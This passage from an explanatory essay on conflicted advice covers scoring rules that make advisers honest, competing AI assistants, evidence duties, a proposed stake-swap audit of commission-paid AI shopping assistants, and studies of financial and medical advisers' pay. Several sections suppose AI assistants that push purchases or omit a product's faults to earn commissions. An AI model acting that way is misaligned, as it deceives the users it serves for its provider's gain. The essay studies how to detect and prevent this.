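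If the assistant believes the probability is 0.4, the same lie costs it only k × 0.1², so k must be at least 100c. With a $10 commission, the penalty for a single forecast could then reach $1,000. A score based on the buyer's own decision needs less weight. Under that score, a lie costs the assistant b times the buyer's expected loss, 1 − 2p, which shrinks more slowly than the squared term as p approaches 0.5.

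| Assistant's belief p | Brier weight k needed | Weight b needed on the buyer's own gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4c | c |
| 0.2 | 11c | 1.7c |
| 0.4 | 100c | 5c |
| 0.49 | 10,000c | 50c |

No finite weight works for every belief below 0.5. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, instead subtracts the stake. If S is a proper score and B(d, x) is what the adviser gains from decision d when the outcome is x, the client pays

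C(q, x) = S(q, x) − B(d, x), where d is the decision she takes after the report q.

The adviser's total income is then S(q, x), which no longer depends on its stake in the decision. Boutilier proves that honest reporting is optimal at every belief if and only if the payment has this form. In the commission example, the client deducts c whenever she buys. Even a very small Brier penalty then gives the assistant a strict incentive to be honest.

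In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall that belongs to the forecaster's relative. The mayor only has to promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the venue she picks. The forecaster doesn't need to know how likely rain must be for the mayor to move indoors.

A deduction may make the adviser unwilling to take part. An assistant that expects the user to buy anyway would rather say nothing and keep its commission. To make sure that it takes part whatever it expects her to do, somebody has to guarantee it at least what it would earn from the decision that pays it most. In the commission example, that means paying it c for every non-sale, which is the equal margin again. Under full disclosure, 70 percent of users don't buy, so this costs 0.7c per user, or $7 for a $10 commission. The information is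 worth $30 to the user on average if a good purchase gains her $100 and a bad one loses her $100, but if each figure is $20, it is worth only $6, which is less than the $7 cost.

Boutilier recommends using experts whose interests are close to the client's, whose stakes are small, or who have to provide a forecast anyway. The last group includes employees, such as the division head in Boutilier's example, who forecasts demand for a product that would increase her influence in the company.

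The client also has to know the stake. Boutilier shows that if she knows each of the adviser's possible gains only to within a range of width δ, a false report can earn the adviser at most 2δ more than an honest one. The limit falls to δ if she always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint. With a quadratic score, the largest possible distortion of the report is proportional to the square root of δ, so she has to cut δ to a quarter to halve the distortion.

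For example, suppose she knows the commission is between $8 and $12, deducts $10, and sets the Brier weight at $200. This leaves a stake of at most $2, which can change her decision only if the assistant's belief is within √(2/200) = 0.1 of her threshold. Without the deduction, she would need a weight of $1,200 for the same protection, because the commission may be as high as $12. Boutilier also suggests making the penalty steepest around the beliefs at which she would change her decision, since misreports elsewhere don't harm her.

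A deduction fails if the seller pays the adviser secretly. The seller has a motive to do so, just as the firms in Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani's model raise advisers' bonuses when a regulator raises their liability.

### Advisers with opposite stakes

A second adviser can supply what the first leaves out. Suppose two assistants know whether a product suits a customer, and each has committed to a rule for what to tell her. The seller's assistant earns c if she buys, and a rival's assistant earns c if she doesn't. If their messages leave her unsure but willing to buy, the rival's assistant gains by revealing whether the product suits her, because she will then sometimes refuse. If the messages leave her unsure and unwilling to buy, the seller's assistant gains by revealing it, so in equilibrium she learns whether the product suits her.

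If both assistants earn c when she buys, neither has a reason to correct the other. The policy under which she buys 60 percent of the time and gains nothing is still an equilibrium, however many such assistants she consults.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) find that competition has no general effect on how much senders reveal. But it never produces less information than collusion would, whatever the senders want, if, roughly, each sender can add any further information to what the others reveal. Collusion is a low standard, though. For example, two assistants on the same commission would collude on the policy that sells 60 percent of the time.

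In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment (*Competition in Persuasion*), two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than a single sender did.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study AI assistants whose interests partly match the user's. They assume that some weighted average of the assistants' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and state. In their example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which favours better treatments but also favours its sponsoring company's drugs.

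Suppose there are two drugs and two models, and each model gets a bonus s when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the models' utilities is then s/2 higher than the doctor's whichever drug she chooses, and subtracting a constant makes them equal, so ε is zero. If the best treatment may be no drug, the average is s/2 too high for either drug but correct for no drug, and the best constant leaves ε = s/4. As with equal margins, the biases cancel when the choice is only between products, but not when it includes buying nothing.

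Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. Each assistant could switch to the policy of a perfectly aligned one, but in equilibrium none of them gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise either. That average is close to the user's own utility, so she can't gain much from the switch. In the drug example, she loses at most s/2.

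The argument works only if the switch has the same effect whichever assistant makes it. This is true if an aligned assistant could tell the user her best action. Collina and colleagues also prove the result without this requirement for a user who compares the assistants in advance and then consults only the best one. In both cases she must know how each assistant behaves.

They then tested whether a weighted average of imperfect models can match a user's judgements. They made 100 AI judges by rephrasing a single prompt, then compared the judges' scores with a model's answers to the original prompt for 1,000 ethical scenarios, and with the average human rating for films. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single judge on the ethical scenarios and 71 percent lower on the films. A simple average did worse than the best single judge on the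 films.

These results are only weak evidence about commercial stakes. The judges differed mostly by accident, and accidental errors tend to cancel, but errors caused by an interest in sales that all the providers share would not. The tests also measure average error, while the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error.

A user with only one assistant has no such protection. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) model a user who must guess a list of yes-or-no facts and an assistant that wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent, the assistant can garble its message about each one separately, as in the commission example, and she guesses no better than she would alone. If the facts are linked, a message about one may reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six linked facts in which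 she can guess 26 percent more of them correctly than she could alone, and they prove that the improvement cannot exceed 50 percent.

### A duty to show evidence

An assistant with only one biased interest may still reveal everything if it can prove what it knows. Suppose a product has one of ten grades and buyers pay according to the grade they expect. The seller of a grade 10 product proves its grade. Silence then means grade 9 or lower, so the seller of a grade 9 product proves its grade too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this *unravelling*.

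Unravelling can stop if the buyer doesn't know whether the seller has any evidence. Suppose a product suits 60 percent of buyers, and the assistant has a conclusive test result for 30 percent of them. It shows the good results and hides the bad ones. It is then silent with 82 percent of buyers, the 70 percent without a result and the 12 percent with a bad one. When a buyer is shown nothing, the probability that the product suits her is 0.42/0.82, or about 0.51, so she buys. The 12 percent with bad results therefore buy a product they would have refused if they had seen them. If the assistant had results for more than a third of buyers, the probability after silence would fall below 0.5 and a buyer shown nothing would not buy.

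A legal duty to hand over test results would protect those 12 percent even if they weren't suspicious. But it would give the assistant a reason not to test. In this example every untested buyer buys, whereas only 60 percent would buy after a test with a published result. The duty would therefore have to require testing as well as disclosure of the results.

The duty is also limited to what somebody can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention restorers of historic cars who photograph each step of their work. The photographs prove that the restorer did the work, but not that the car needed it. Similarly, an AI assistant's provider can hand over a log of the products and reviews that the assistant retrieved, but can't easily produce a record of what the model learned in training and left out of its reply.

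### Telling the person about the stake

A buyer who doesn't know about the commission may believe the assistant when it says "buy". If the assistant faces no penalty for what it says, it says "buy" to everyone. In the original example, where the product suits 30 percent of buyers, a buyer who follows this advice loses 0.4 on average. Once she learns about the commission, she ignores the advice and loses nothing. But she still gets none of the 0.3 that the information was worth, because knowing about the commission doesn't tell her whether the product suits her.

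Warning people about an adviser's stake can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from others who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high, not when it was accurate. These advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after a warning because they feel freer to do so and because they expect their advice to be discounted.

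The advisers in that experiment couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could refuse a conflict did so more often when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more to change which stakes advisers accept than how clients interpret their advice. It also makes the other remedies possible. A client can't deduct a commission she doesn't know about, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer's customers can punish unequal margins only because they know what each repair costs the seller.

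### Assistants funded by advertising or commissions

For an AI assistant, the developer can remove the stake by leaving sales revenue out of the training reward. This avoids the cost of persuading the adviser to take part, since a model can't turn down the work to keep its commission. But the developer still has a stake in sales. Suppose it trains 20 versions of an assistant without any reward for sales, then releases the one that sells the most in a trial. If the versions differ by chance in how readily they recommend a purchase, it will tend to release a pushy one. So the developer also has to leave revenue out of how it selects models.

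Labelled ads next to the answer leave a similar problem. The provider may earn more when the answer makes the user more inclined to buy, even if no advertiser influences the text. A subscription comes closer to equal margins, because the provider earns the same from a user whether or not she buys the product, but it still gives the provider a reason to keep her subscribed.

A second assistant helps most if its provider doesn't also profit from the purchase. If every provider earns the same commission on any sale, every weighted average of their interests includes that commission. Competition for users could still help if each assistant earns a commission only on its own sales. In the commission example, a user who could compare two assistants' policies would choose the more informative one. Each would then try to reveal more than the other until both revealed everything, and each would earn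 an average of 0.15c per user. But a user who buys a laptop every few years has little chance to notice which assistant gives better advice.

### The stake-swap audit

Under full disclosure, the advice depends on the facts and not on who pays. An auditor can test this by giving the assistant the same question, user and product data several times, changing only whether there is a commission on product A, product B, both or neither. If the assistant recommends A more often when A carries the commission, the commission is influencing which product it recommends. The auditor also needs to compare "both" with "neither", because an assistant that pushes every user to buy something may still choose fairly between A and B.

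The choice of audit cases matters because a small stake changes the advice only when the decision is close. With a Brier weight of 100c, the commission affects advice only on products whose probability of suiting the user is between 0.4 and 0.5. An audit that used only obviously good and obviously bad products would not detect the commission's effect.

The auditor also needs many replies, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the recommendation rate from 40 to 50 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs nearly 400 replies under each arrangement. Detecting a rise from 40 to 42 percent takes about 9,500 under each.

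Counting recommendations will miss an assistant that recommends the same product but leaves out its faults when the commission is higher. The auditor can also show each reply to readers who don't know about the commission and ask them to rate how likely the product is to suit the user. If their ratings rise with the commission, the assistant has changed what it tells the user, even if every sentence is true.

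An assistant's advice may change with the commission even when the assistant is unbiased. If makers of poor products tend to pay higher commissions, an honest assistant may treat a high commission as evidence against the product. To prevent this, the product data should be complete enough that the commission adds no information about quality.

The auditor's method for swapping the stake depends on where the stake came from. If the provider describes the commission in the assistant's instructions, the auditor can edit the instructions. If the provider trained the model on sales revenue, editing the instructions may change nothing, because the model has learned to favour sales. The auditor then needs two versions of the model that differ only in the commission used in training, and usually only the provider can supply them.

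An assistant can pass the audit and still withhold information. For example, if it never mentions that a laptop's battery was recalled, no matter who pays, its advice doesn't change with the stake. So the auditor also has to compare each reply with the facts the assistant had.

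## What pay does to financial advice

Researchers can often see both what a financial adviser earned from a sale and what the client could have bought instead, so finance offers some of the clearest evidence on how pay changes advice. The four main ways to pay an adviser are a commission on sales, a flat or hourly fee, a percentage of the client's assets, and a performance fee, none of which is a share of the client's utility.

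### Four ways to pay an adviser

Suppose a client inherits $50,000 and owes $50,000 on a loan at 7 percent interest. If she repays the loan, she saves $3,500 a year in interest. If she buys an index fund, which copies a market index at low cost, she gains $3,000 in an average year. An actively managed fund, whose managers pick the investments, holds similar shares but charges her $500 more a year, so she gains $2,500.

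The table shows what each piece of advice earns the adviser in the first year. The client's gains are shown before she pays the adviser, and the last column assumes that the adviser also bears 20 percent of any loss.

| Advice | Her average gain | 3% commission on the active fund | Flat fee | 1% of assets | 20% of investment profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the loan | $3,500 | $0 | $500 | $0 | $0 |
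| Buy the index fund | $3,000 | $0 | $500 | $500 | $600 |
| Buy the active fund | $2,500 | $1,500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The commission rewards only the worst of the three choices. It also rewards needless trading, or "churning". *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015) lists churning and expensive investments as the two things that commissions encourage. If the client moves to another such fund every two years, the adviser collects $1,500 each time, or $7,500 over ten years.

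A flat fee gives the adviser equal margins on every choice, including buying nothing. The adviser has no reason to hide anything, but also no financial reason to ask whether the client has a loan. An hourly fee rewards complexity. At $250 an hour, telling her to repay the loan might earn the adviser $250, while a plan with twelve funds and regular reviews could take ten hours and earn $2,500. She also pays for every question she asks, so she may keep the conversation short and never mention the loan.

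An adviser who charges 1% of assets a year has a small stake in a client's investment results. If better advice makes the client's portfolio $1,000 larger, the adviser earns another $10 a year, while persuading her to hand over another $50,000 earns the adviser $500. The adviser therefore gains far more by attracting and keeping money than by investing it well, and loses income when a client withdraws money to repay a debt, buy a home or give to her children.

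A performance fee looks most like a share of the client's utility. In the table, it ranks the two funds correctly but leaves out the $3,500 of interest the client would save by repaying the loan. Basing the fee on her whole net worth would count the interest, but it would also reward the adviser for discouraging her from spending money on holidays.

Paying an adviser a share of profits also encourages gambling if the adviser doesn't bear losses. An adviser who takes 20 percent of profits earns $400 from a certain gain of $2,000, but an average of $1,000 from an even chance of gaining or losing $10,000. Even if the adviser shares the losses, the fee depends on the client's gains and losses in dollars, not on the client's utility.

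### What advisers recommend

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers with different investment portfolios to present as their own. The advisers worked in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012). Some auditors presented portfolios that chased returns by holding whatever had recently done well. Clients who invest this way trade often, which benefits an adviser on commission. Other auditors presented a large holding of one company's stock, or a diversified set of very low-fee index funds, which earn advisers little.

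The advisers in the study encouraged clients who were chasing returns to continue, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio of index funds. An adviser who wanted the best for these clients would have advised against chasing returns and left the index funds in place.

Because the researchers chose the portfolios, differences between real clients can't explain this pattern. But the audits can't show what the advisers believed. An adviser who sincerely thought that skilled managers beat the index would also have told clients to give up their index funds.

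That explanation is harder to defend for the life insurance agents in India studied in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017). The study took place in Chennai in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's *Bad Advice*. Agents overwhelmingly recommended *strictly dominated* products, meaning that customers could have done better with another available choice whatever happened. The main example is whole life insurance, which combines insurance with savings. A customer could instead buy term insurance, which covers a fixed number of years and costs much less, and save the difference.

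The agents also adapted their advice to what uninformed customers already believed, even when those beliefs were wrong. Agents who were merely mistaken about insurance would not have changed their advice to match each customer's opinion. Anagol and colleagues also found that agents seemed to aim for the largest premiums, which determined their commissions. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013), reports that when agents had to disclose the commission on one product, they switched to recommending others that paid well and required no disclosure.

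*Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) gives even clearer evidence from the US market for reverse convertible bonds, which pay high interest but may return shares instead of cash if the share price falls. Banks sometimes issued two versions that were identical except that one cost the buyer more. Brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the expensive version, and many people bought it even though no forecast of the share price could justify doing so.

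The study's data cover one-year bonds issued between 2008 and 2012, and the issuer paid the broker's commission (summarized in Alpha Architect, 2020). In an earlier draft, *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, Egan (2014) put the extra commission at 1.12 percentage points, or $112 on a $10,000 sale, and found that customers bought more of the expensive bonds than the cheap ones.

In Egan's model, the difficulty of searching plays a large role alongside commissions, since a customer who could easily compare every bond would find the cheaper one without a broker. Commissions make that difficulty more harmful, because they give the broker who should save her the search a reason to recommend the more expensive bond.

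### Advisers who believe their own advice

In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that Canadian advisers mostly invested their own money as their clients did. They traded frequently, chased returns, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. If they had recommended costly funds only for the commission, their own accounts should have looked different from their clients'.

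A 2017 draft of the study covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large mutual fund dealers between 1999 and 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*. Funds that simply track an index made up 1.2 percent of the average adviser's portfolio and 1.5 percent of the average client's. After costs, advisers' returns were −3 percent a year, about the same as their clients'. (The study compares returns with those of investments carrying similar risks, so this doesn't mean that the accounts shrank by 3 percent a year.)

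Advisers kept holding these funds after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to reassure. The simplest explanation is that they believed in the funds.

Giving the adviser a share of the client's utility, however large, would not correct such a belief. Suppose the active fund in the first example will earn the client $2,500 a year, but the adviser thinks it will earn $4,000. The adviser also knows that the index fund will earn $3,000. With a 10 percent share, the adviser expects $400 from the active fund and $300 from the index fund, so the adviser recommends the active fund and honestly explains why. Doubling the share would double both figures, and the adviser would still recommend the active fund. These Canadian advisers bore all the gains and losses in their own accounts, and they still chose the costly funds.

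The study doesn't show that commissions are harmless. In their 2015 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, although differences in beliefs explained most of the variation in what advisers earned from clients. Pay may also influence who becomes an adviser. A firm that earns its money from commissions has a reason to hire people who believe in the funds it sells, and to teach its other advisers to believe in them. Changing the pay might then improve advice slowly, as the firm hires and trains different people, even if it had no effect on current advisers.

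The Canadian and American findings are compatible, because a broker doesn't need a false belief to prefer the more expensive of two identical bonds when it pays twice the commission. But the remedies differ. Moving the commission from one product to another would expose the bond broker, but it wouldn't change the advice of an adviser who sincerely believes in the funds they recommend. To correct that belief, someone has to show how the funds performed against an index fund, after costs and over many years.

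Sincere advisers may also fail to tailor their advice. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that Canadian advisers put clients into similar portfolios regardless of the clients' attitude to risk and stage of life. An adviser's own holdings were a good predictor of the client's holdings, even after the researchers accounted for the client's characteristics.

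### A legal duty to the client

A *fiduciary duty* obliges an adviser to act in the client's interest. The adviser can still earn a commission but may face legal costs for bad advice, much like the fine for unsuitable sales discussed earlier. Two studies measured the duty's effects on annuities, which are contracts people buy from an insurer to save for retirement or to receive an income during it.

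Egan, Ge and Tang (2020), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, found that sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them, were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. The US Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary rule for advice on retirement accounts in April 2015 and finalized it a year later.

Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 percent between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, while sales of all variable annuities fell by only 19 percent, from $32 billion to $26 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. The fiduciary rule had not yet taken effect, so the prospect of it seems to have changed what firms sold. Insurers also offered relatively more low-expense products.

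The sales figures alone don't show whether investors gained, because some people who would have bought an annuity may have ended up with something worse. Egan and colleagues estimated this with a model of the market and concluded that, under conservative assumptions, investors were better off. Anything else that changed during that year could also have distorted the comparison over time.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, avoided that problem by comparing US states where courts hold brokers to a fiduciary duty with states where they do not. Using records of individual sales of deferred annuities, whose payments start at a later date, they found that the duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. On $100,000 growing at 5 percent, that adds about $3,900 over ten years. Among buyers of variable annuities,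 the duty shifted purchases towards products with lower fees and a wider choice of investments.

The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16 percent. Lawyers and paperwork cost a firm money however good its advice is, which alone would drive out good and bad firms alike. But the duty may also make bad advice more expensive to give, which is its purpose. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated from the mix of products still on sale that both effects mattered. An earlier version of the paper, *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019), found in simulations that a stricter federal standard could improve advice further, but with fewer firms left to give it.

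### Banning commissions

The United Kingdom and the Netherlands went further. Since the end of 2012, UK advisers have not been allowed to take commissions from product providers for new retail investment advice, but they can still take them on mortgages and on insurance without an investment element. The Netherlands banned commissions on mortgages, life insurance and other complex products in 2013, and on investment services in 2014.

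In the UK, sales moved away from products that had paid high commissions, and fund prices fell. A typical actively managed fund had charged 1.5 percent a year and passed about half of that to advisers and the online platforms that sold it. After the ban, fund companies offered versions without these payments for about 0.75 percent. Advised clients then had to pay the adviser separately, often another 0.5 to 1 percent a year, so their total costs fell by much less, if at all. Dutch banks also replaced payments from fund companies with fees that clients pay directly. Cheap index funds and online platforms were spreading anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the change the bans caused.

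Many UK advisers replaced commissions with a percentage of assets. This gave them less reason to favour one fund over another, but they still earned more when a client invested money than when she used it to repay a debt. A fee that the client pays directly can also work like a commission. Some UK advisers charged for advice on leaving a guaranteed workplace pension only if the client went ahead, so they earned nothing by telling her to keep it. The UK regulator banned most such charges in 2020, almost eight years after the ban on commissions.

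The main objection to a ban on commissions is that some people will stop getting advice. Several large UK banks stopped advising customers with modest savings around the time of the ban there, and many independent advisers set a minimum portfolio size. Clients may also balk at a fee they can see. Suppose a consultation costs the adviser $600. A 3 percent commission on a $30,000 investment brings in $900, and the client may never notice it. The same client may refuse to pay a smaller fee of $600 in advance.

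Whether conflicted advice is better than none depends on what the client would do without it. Suppose a client without debts would otherwise leave her $50,000 in a bank account that pays $500 a year. An adviser on commission would put her into the active fund, which earns her an average of $2,500 a year. If commissions were banned, an adviser would recommend the index fund and charge her $300 a year, leaving her an average gain of $2,700. The ban gains her $200 a year if she keeps her adviser and costs her $2,000 a year if she doesn't, so it helps such clients on average only if fewer than one in eleven lose their advisers.

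If the commission fund is worse and gains her only $1,500, the ban helps on average as long as fewer than 55 percent of clients lose their advisers. And if those who lose their advisers buy an index fund on their own, the ban helps them too. (These figures leave out the risk of investing, which a client with little to spare may be right to avoid.)

The objection has some support from Foerster and colleagues, who found that advisers led Canadian clients to take more risk and so raised their expected returns. But clients whose accounts trail comparable investments by 3 percent a year may lose much of what they gain by leaving the bank. A ban could also raise annuity prices. People who expect to live long have the most reason to buy an annuity without being persuaded, and if a ban leaves mostly those buyers, insurers will have to pay for longer on each annuity.

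The case for banning commissions is therefore strongest where they steer clients into very poor products and clients could easily choose something decent on their own, such as a low-fee default pension fund. It is weaker where clients who didn't get conflicted advice would probably leave their savings in a bank account for decades.

### European and American rules in late 2026

The European Union has come close to restricting commissions, but without a general ban. The Council of the EU's *Retail investment strategy* describes the European Commission's proposal of 24 May 2023 as a response to problems that include high fees and commissions. The proposal would have banned commissions on "execution-only" sales, in which the client buys without advice. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped this ban from its position in June 2024, according to the European Parliament's *EU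 strategy for retail investors*. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* explains that the agreement set new tests for when firms may accept commissions and left member states free to ban them, but included no EU-wide ban.

On 12 November 2026 Parliament unexpectedly rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286, with 23 abstentions. Arthur Cox's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) reports that Parliament approved a separate regulation on the information sheets that investors receive, by 311 votes to 261.

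The vote is weak evidence of how Parliament views commissions, because opponents of the rules had different reasons. dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* quotes a leading Social Democrat who criticized the missing commission ban and a conservative who objected to new layers of regulation. The European fund industry's association had also urged members to vote no, partly because of the new test for commissions.

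Members can now propose amendments before another vote, but new negotiations with the Council are more likely, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo rechaza la directiva de la estrategia de inversión minorista* (2026). Until a new text passes, the older EU rules apply. Advisers who call themselves independent may not keep commissions. Others may accept them if they tell the client and the payment is meant to improve the service.

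US courts have struck down two federal attempts to extend fiduciary duty to more retirement advice. An appeals court vacated the 2016 rule in 2018. The Department of Labor issued another in 2024, which would have applied the highest legal standard of care to one-time advice on moving savings out of a 401(k), an employer-provided retirement account (Bloomberg Government, *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*, 2026). Two federal courts in Texas vacated that rule as well.

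The US Department of Labor (2026) removed the 2024 rule from its regulations on 18 March 2026 and said it had no current plans to write another. It considered the rule wrong to treat brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries when clients had no relationship of trust and confidence with them. The removal took effect on 20 April, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026).

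The department has gone back to a five-part test from 1975. One part requires the adviser to give advice regularly, so a single recommendation to move a 401(k) will often fall outside the test. Yet the adviser may have more at stake in that recommendation than in any other. An outside adviser who charges 1 percent of assets earns nothing if a worker leaves $200,000 in her employer's plan, but earns $2,000 a year if she moves the money to the adviser and keeps it there.

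## What pay does to medical advice

A doctor often recommends a treatment and then earns money by providing it, much as a broker earns a commission on a fund. Medicine differs from finance in two ways. An insurer usually pays most of the bill, so a patient may want care that costs more than it is worth. And some ways of paying doctors reward them for doing less.

### Payment per service and a fixed sum per patient

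Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, used to repay hospitals for the cost of each patient's care. In 1983 it began paying them a fixed sum per patient, based on the diagnosis. *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986) models how each payment method affects the amount of hospital care a doctor chooses for a fully insured patient.

The doctor cares about both the patient's benefit and the hospital's profit, and counts $1 of benefit to her as α dollars of profit. Ellis and McGuire think that α usually lies between 0 and 1, because hospitals have more power over doctors than patients do. If another day costs the hospital c and brings in a fee f, the doctor discharges her when

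α b(q) = c − f,

where b(q) is what another day is worth to her after q days.

Suppose α is 0.5, a day costs $200, and after q days another day is worth $1,000 − $100q to the patient. After ten days, staying longer harms her, for example by exposing her to infection. If the cost counts too, the best stay is eight days, when another day is worth the $200 it costs.

| What the hospital receives | Fee per day | Days in hospital | Her benefit | Her benefit minus the cost |
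|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum | $0 | 6 | $4,200 | $3,000 |
| A smaller fixed sum plus half the cost | $100 | 8 | $4,800 | $3,200 |
| The full cost | $200 | 10 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| The full cost plus $50 a day | $250 | 11 | $4,950 | $2,750 |

If the insurer pays the hospital a fixed sum, the doctor sends the patient home too early, because the hospital bears the whole cost of another day and the doctor counts only half of that day's value to her. If the insurer repays the full cost, the doctor ignores the cost and does whatever is best for her. If the hospital also earns a margin, the doctor keeps her in until the stay harms her. Ellis and McGuire show that the best mixture of the two payments is a fixed sum plus a fraction 1 − α of the cost, where α is the share of the patient's benefit that the doctor counts. That fraction is one half here.

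Eight days is best for the patient and the insurer together, but ten is best for the patient, who pays nothing. So even if a doctor told her everything, she might not choose the eight days that Ellis and McGuire consider efficient.

The right mixture also depends on the doctor's α. If the insurer repays half the cost, a doctor with an α of 0.25 discharges the patient after six days and a doctor with an α of 1 after nine. Pay may also affect α, since Ellis and McGuire expect hospitals that receive a fixed sum to favour doctors who put less weight on patients. Such hospitals also gain by admitting patients who need little care and turning away those who need a lot. A mixture weakens both incentives, because the hospital gains less from patients who cost little to treat and loses less on those who cost a lot.

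### Wrong care and misleading advice

The patient in this model accepts whatever the doctor prescribes, so the doctor has no need to mislead her. In practice, honest advice can lead to too much care, because an insured patient may want a scan even if she knows it will probably find nothing. Treatment records therefore show what care patients received, but not whether their doctors misled them. Doctors' recommendations are better evidence about their advice. A prescription is both a recommendation and a part of treatment, because it tells the patient that she needs the drug and allows her to buy it.

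A doctor who is paid a fee for each service gains by telling a patient that she needs a test or treatment, and the patient can check this with a second doctor. A doctor who is paid a fixed sum gains by not mentioning an expensive option, which is harder for the patient to notice because she may not know the option exists.

*Physicians as Persuaders* applies the model of persuasion under commitment to Chinese hospitals. It predicts that doctors respond less to higher fees when patients pay more of the bill themselves, and data from insurance claims support this. The commission example suggests why. Sales in that example could not exceed 60 percent because buyers had to be at least 50 percent sure that the product suited them. If patients who pay more of the bill want to be 75 percent sure, the limit falls to 40 percent. If insurance makes patients willing to accept a treatment that suits only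 30 percent of them, the doctor can sell it to all of them without saying anything about their individual cases.

### How much care doctors provide

Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, tested both kinds of payment on 42 medical students in Bonn. Twenty students earned a fee per service and 22 earned a fixed sum per patient. Each student chose how many services, from 0 to 10, to give each of 15 imaginary patients, after seeing how much each option would pay the student and benefit the patient. The researchers donated the euro value of the patients' benefits to a charity that paid for cataract operations.

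| Number of services best for the patient | Average under a fee per service | Average under a fixed sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 |
| 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 |

Patients who needed little care lost 15 percent of their possible benefit under the fee and 7 percent under the fixed sum. Those who needed the most lost 6 percent under the fee and 17 percent under the fixed sum, though that difference could be due to chance. Only 8 percent of choices maximized the student's income, and six students always chose what was best for the patient. Every student knew what was best, so ignorance can't explain the choices that were worse for the patient. But the students gave no advice, so the experiment shows only how pay affects care.

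*Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) examines how doctors responded when Medicare merged its 210 payment regions into 89 in 1997. The merger raised fees in some places and lowered them in others. Where fees rose by 2 percent, doctors eventually provided about 3 percent more care. The increase was largest for treatments that leave room for judgement, such as cataract surgery, and small for dialysis and cancer procedures.

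Among patients with heart disease, the extra care had no clear effect on deaths, heart attacks or hospital stays, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The data don't show what doctors told these patients. Some doctors may have persuaded patients to have surgery they didn't need, while others may have bought equipment or opened more appointments for people who already wanted treatment.

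### Undercover patients in China

Chinese public hospitals used to add 15 percent to the price of the drugs they sold, and doctors' bonuses often depended on hospital revenue. If a patient said she would buy her drugs elsewhere, the doctor no longer had a financial stake in the prescription. Researchers could therefore remove the stake at random by varying whether patients said this.

Lu and an assistant made 196 visits to Beijing hospitals for *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions* (2014). They posed as relatives seeing doctors on behalf of patients who lived far away, a common practice in China, and brought test results. One patient's triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, were above normal but too low to need drugs under medical guidelines. The table shows how often doctors prescribed a triglyceride drug anyway.

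| | Family will buy at the hospital | Family will buy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has insurance | 64% | 28% |
| Patient has no insurance | 40% | 40% |

The stake increased needless prescriptions only if the patient had insurance. Lu's explanation is that an uninsured patient, who pays the full price, may refuse an expensive prescription, and the hospital then loses the whole sale. When doctors had no stake, they didn't prescribe more for insured patients, so the extra drugs were not simply better care for people who could afford it. The doctors didn't have to say anything false, because the test results already suggested a problem and they only had to leave that impression uncorrected.

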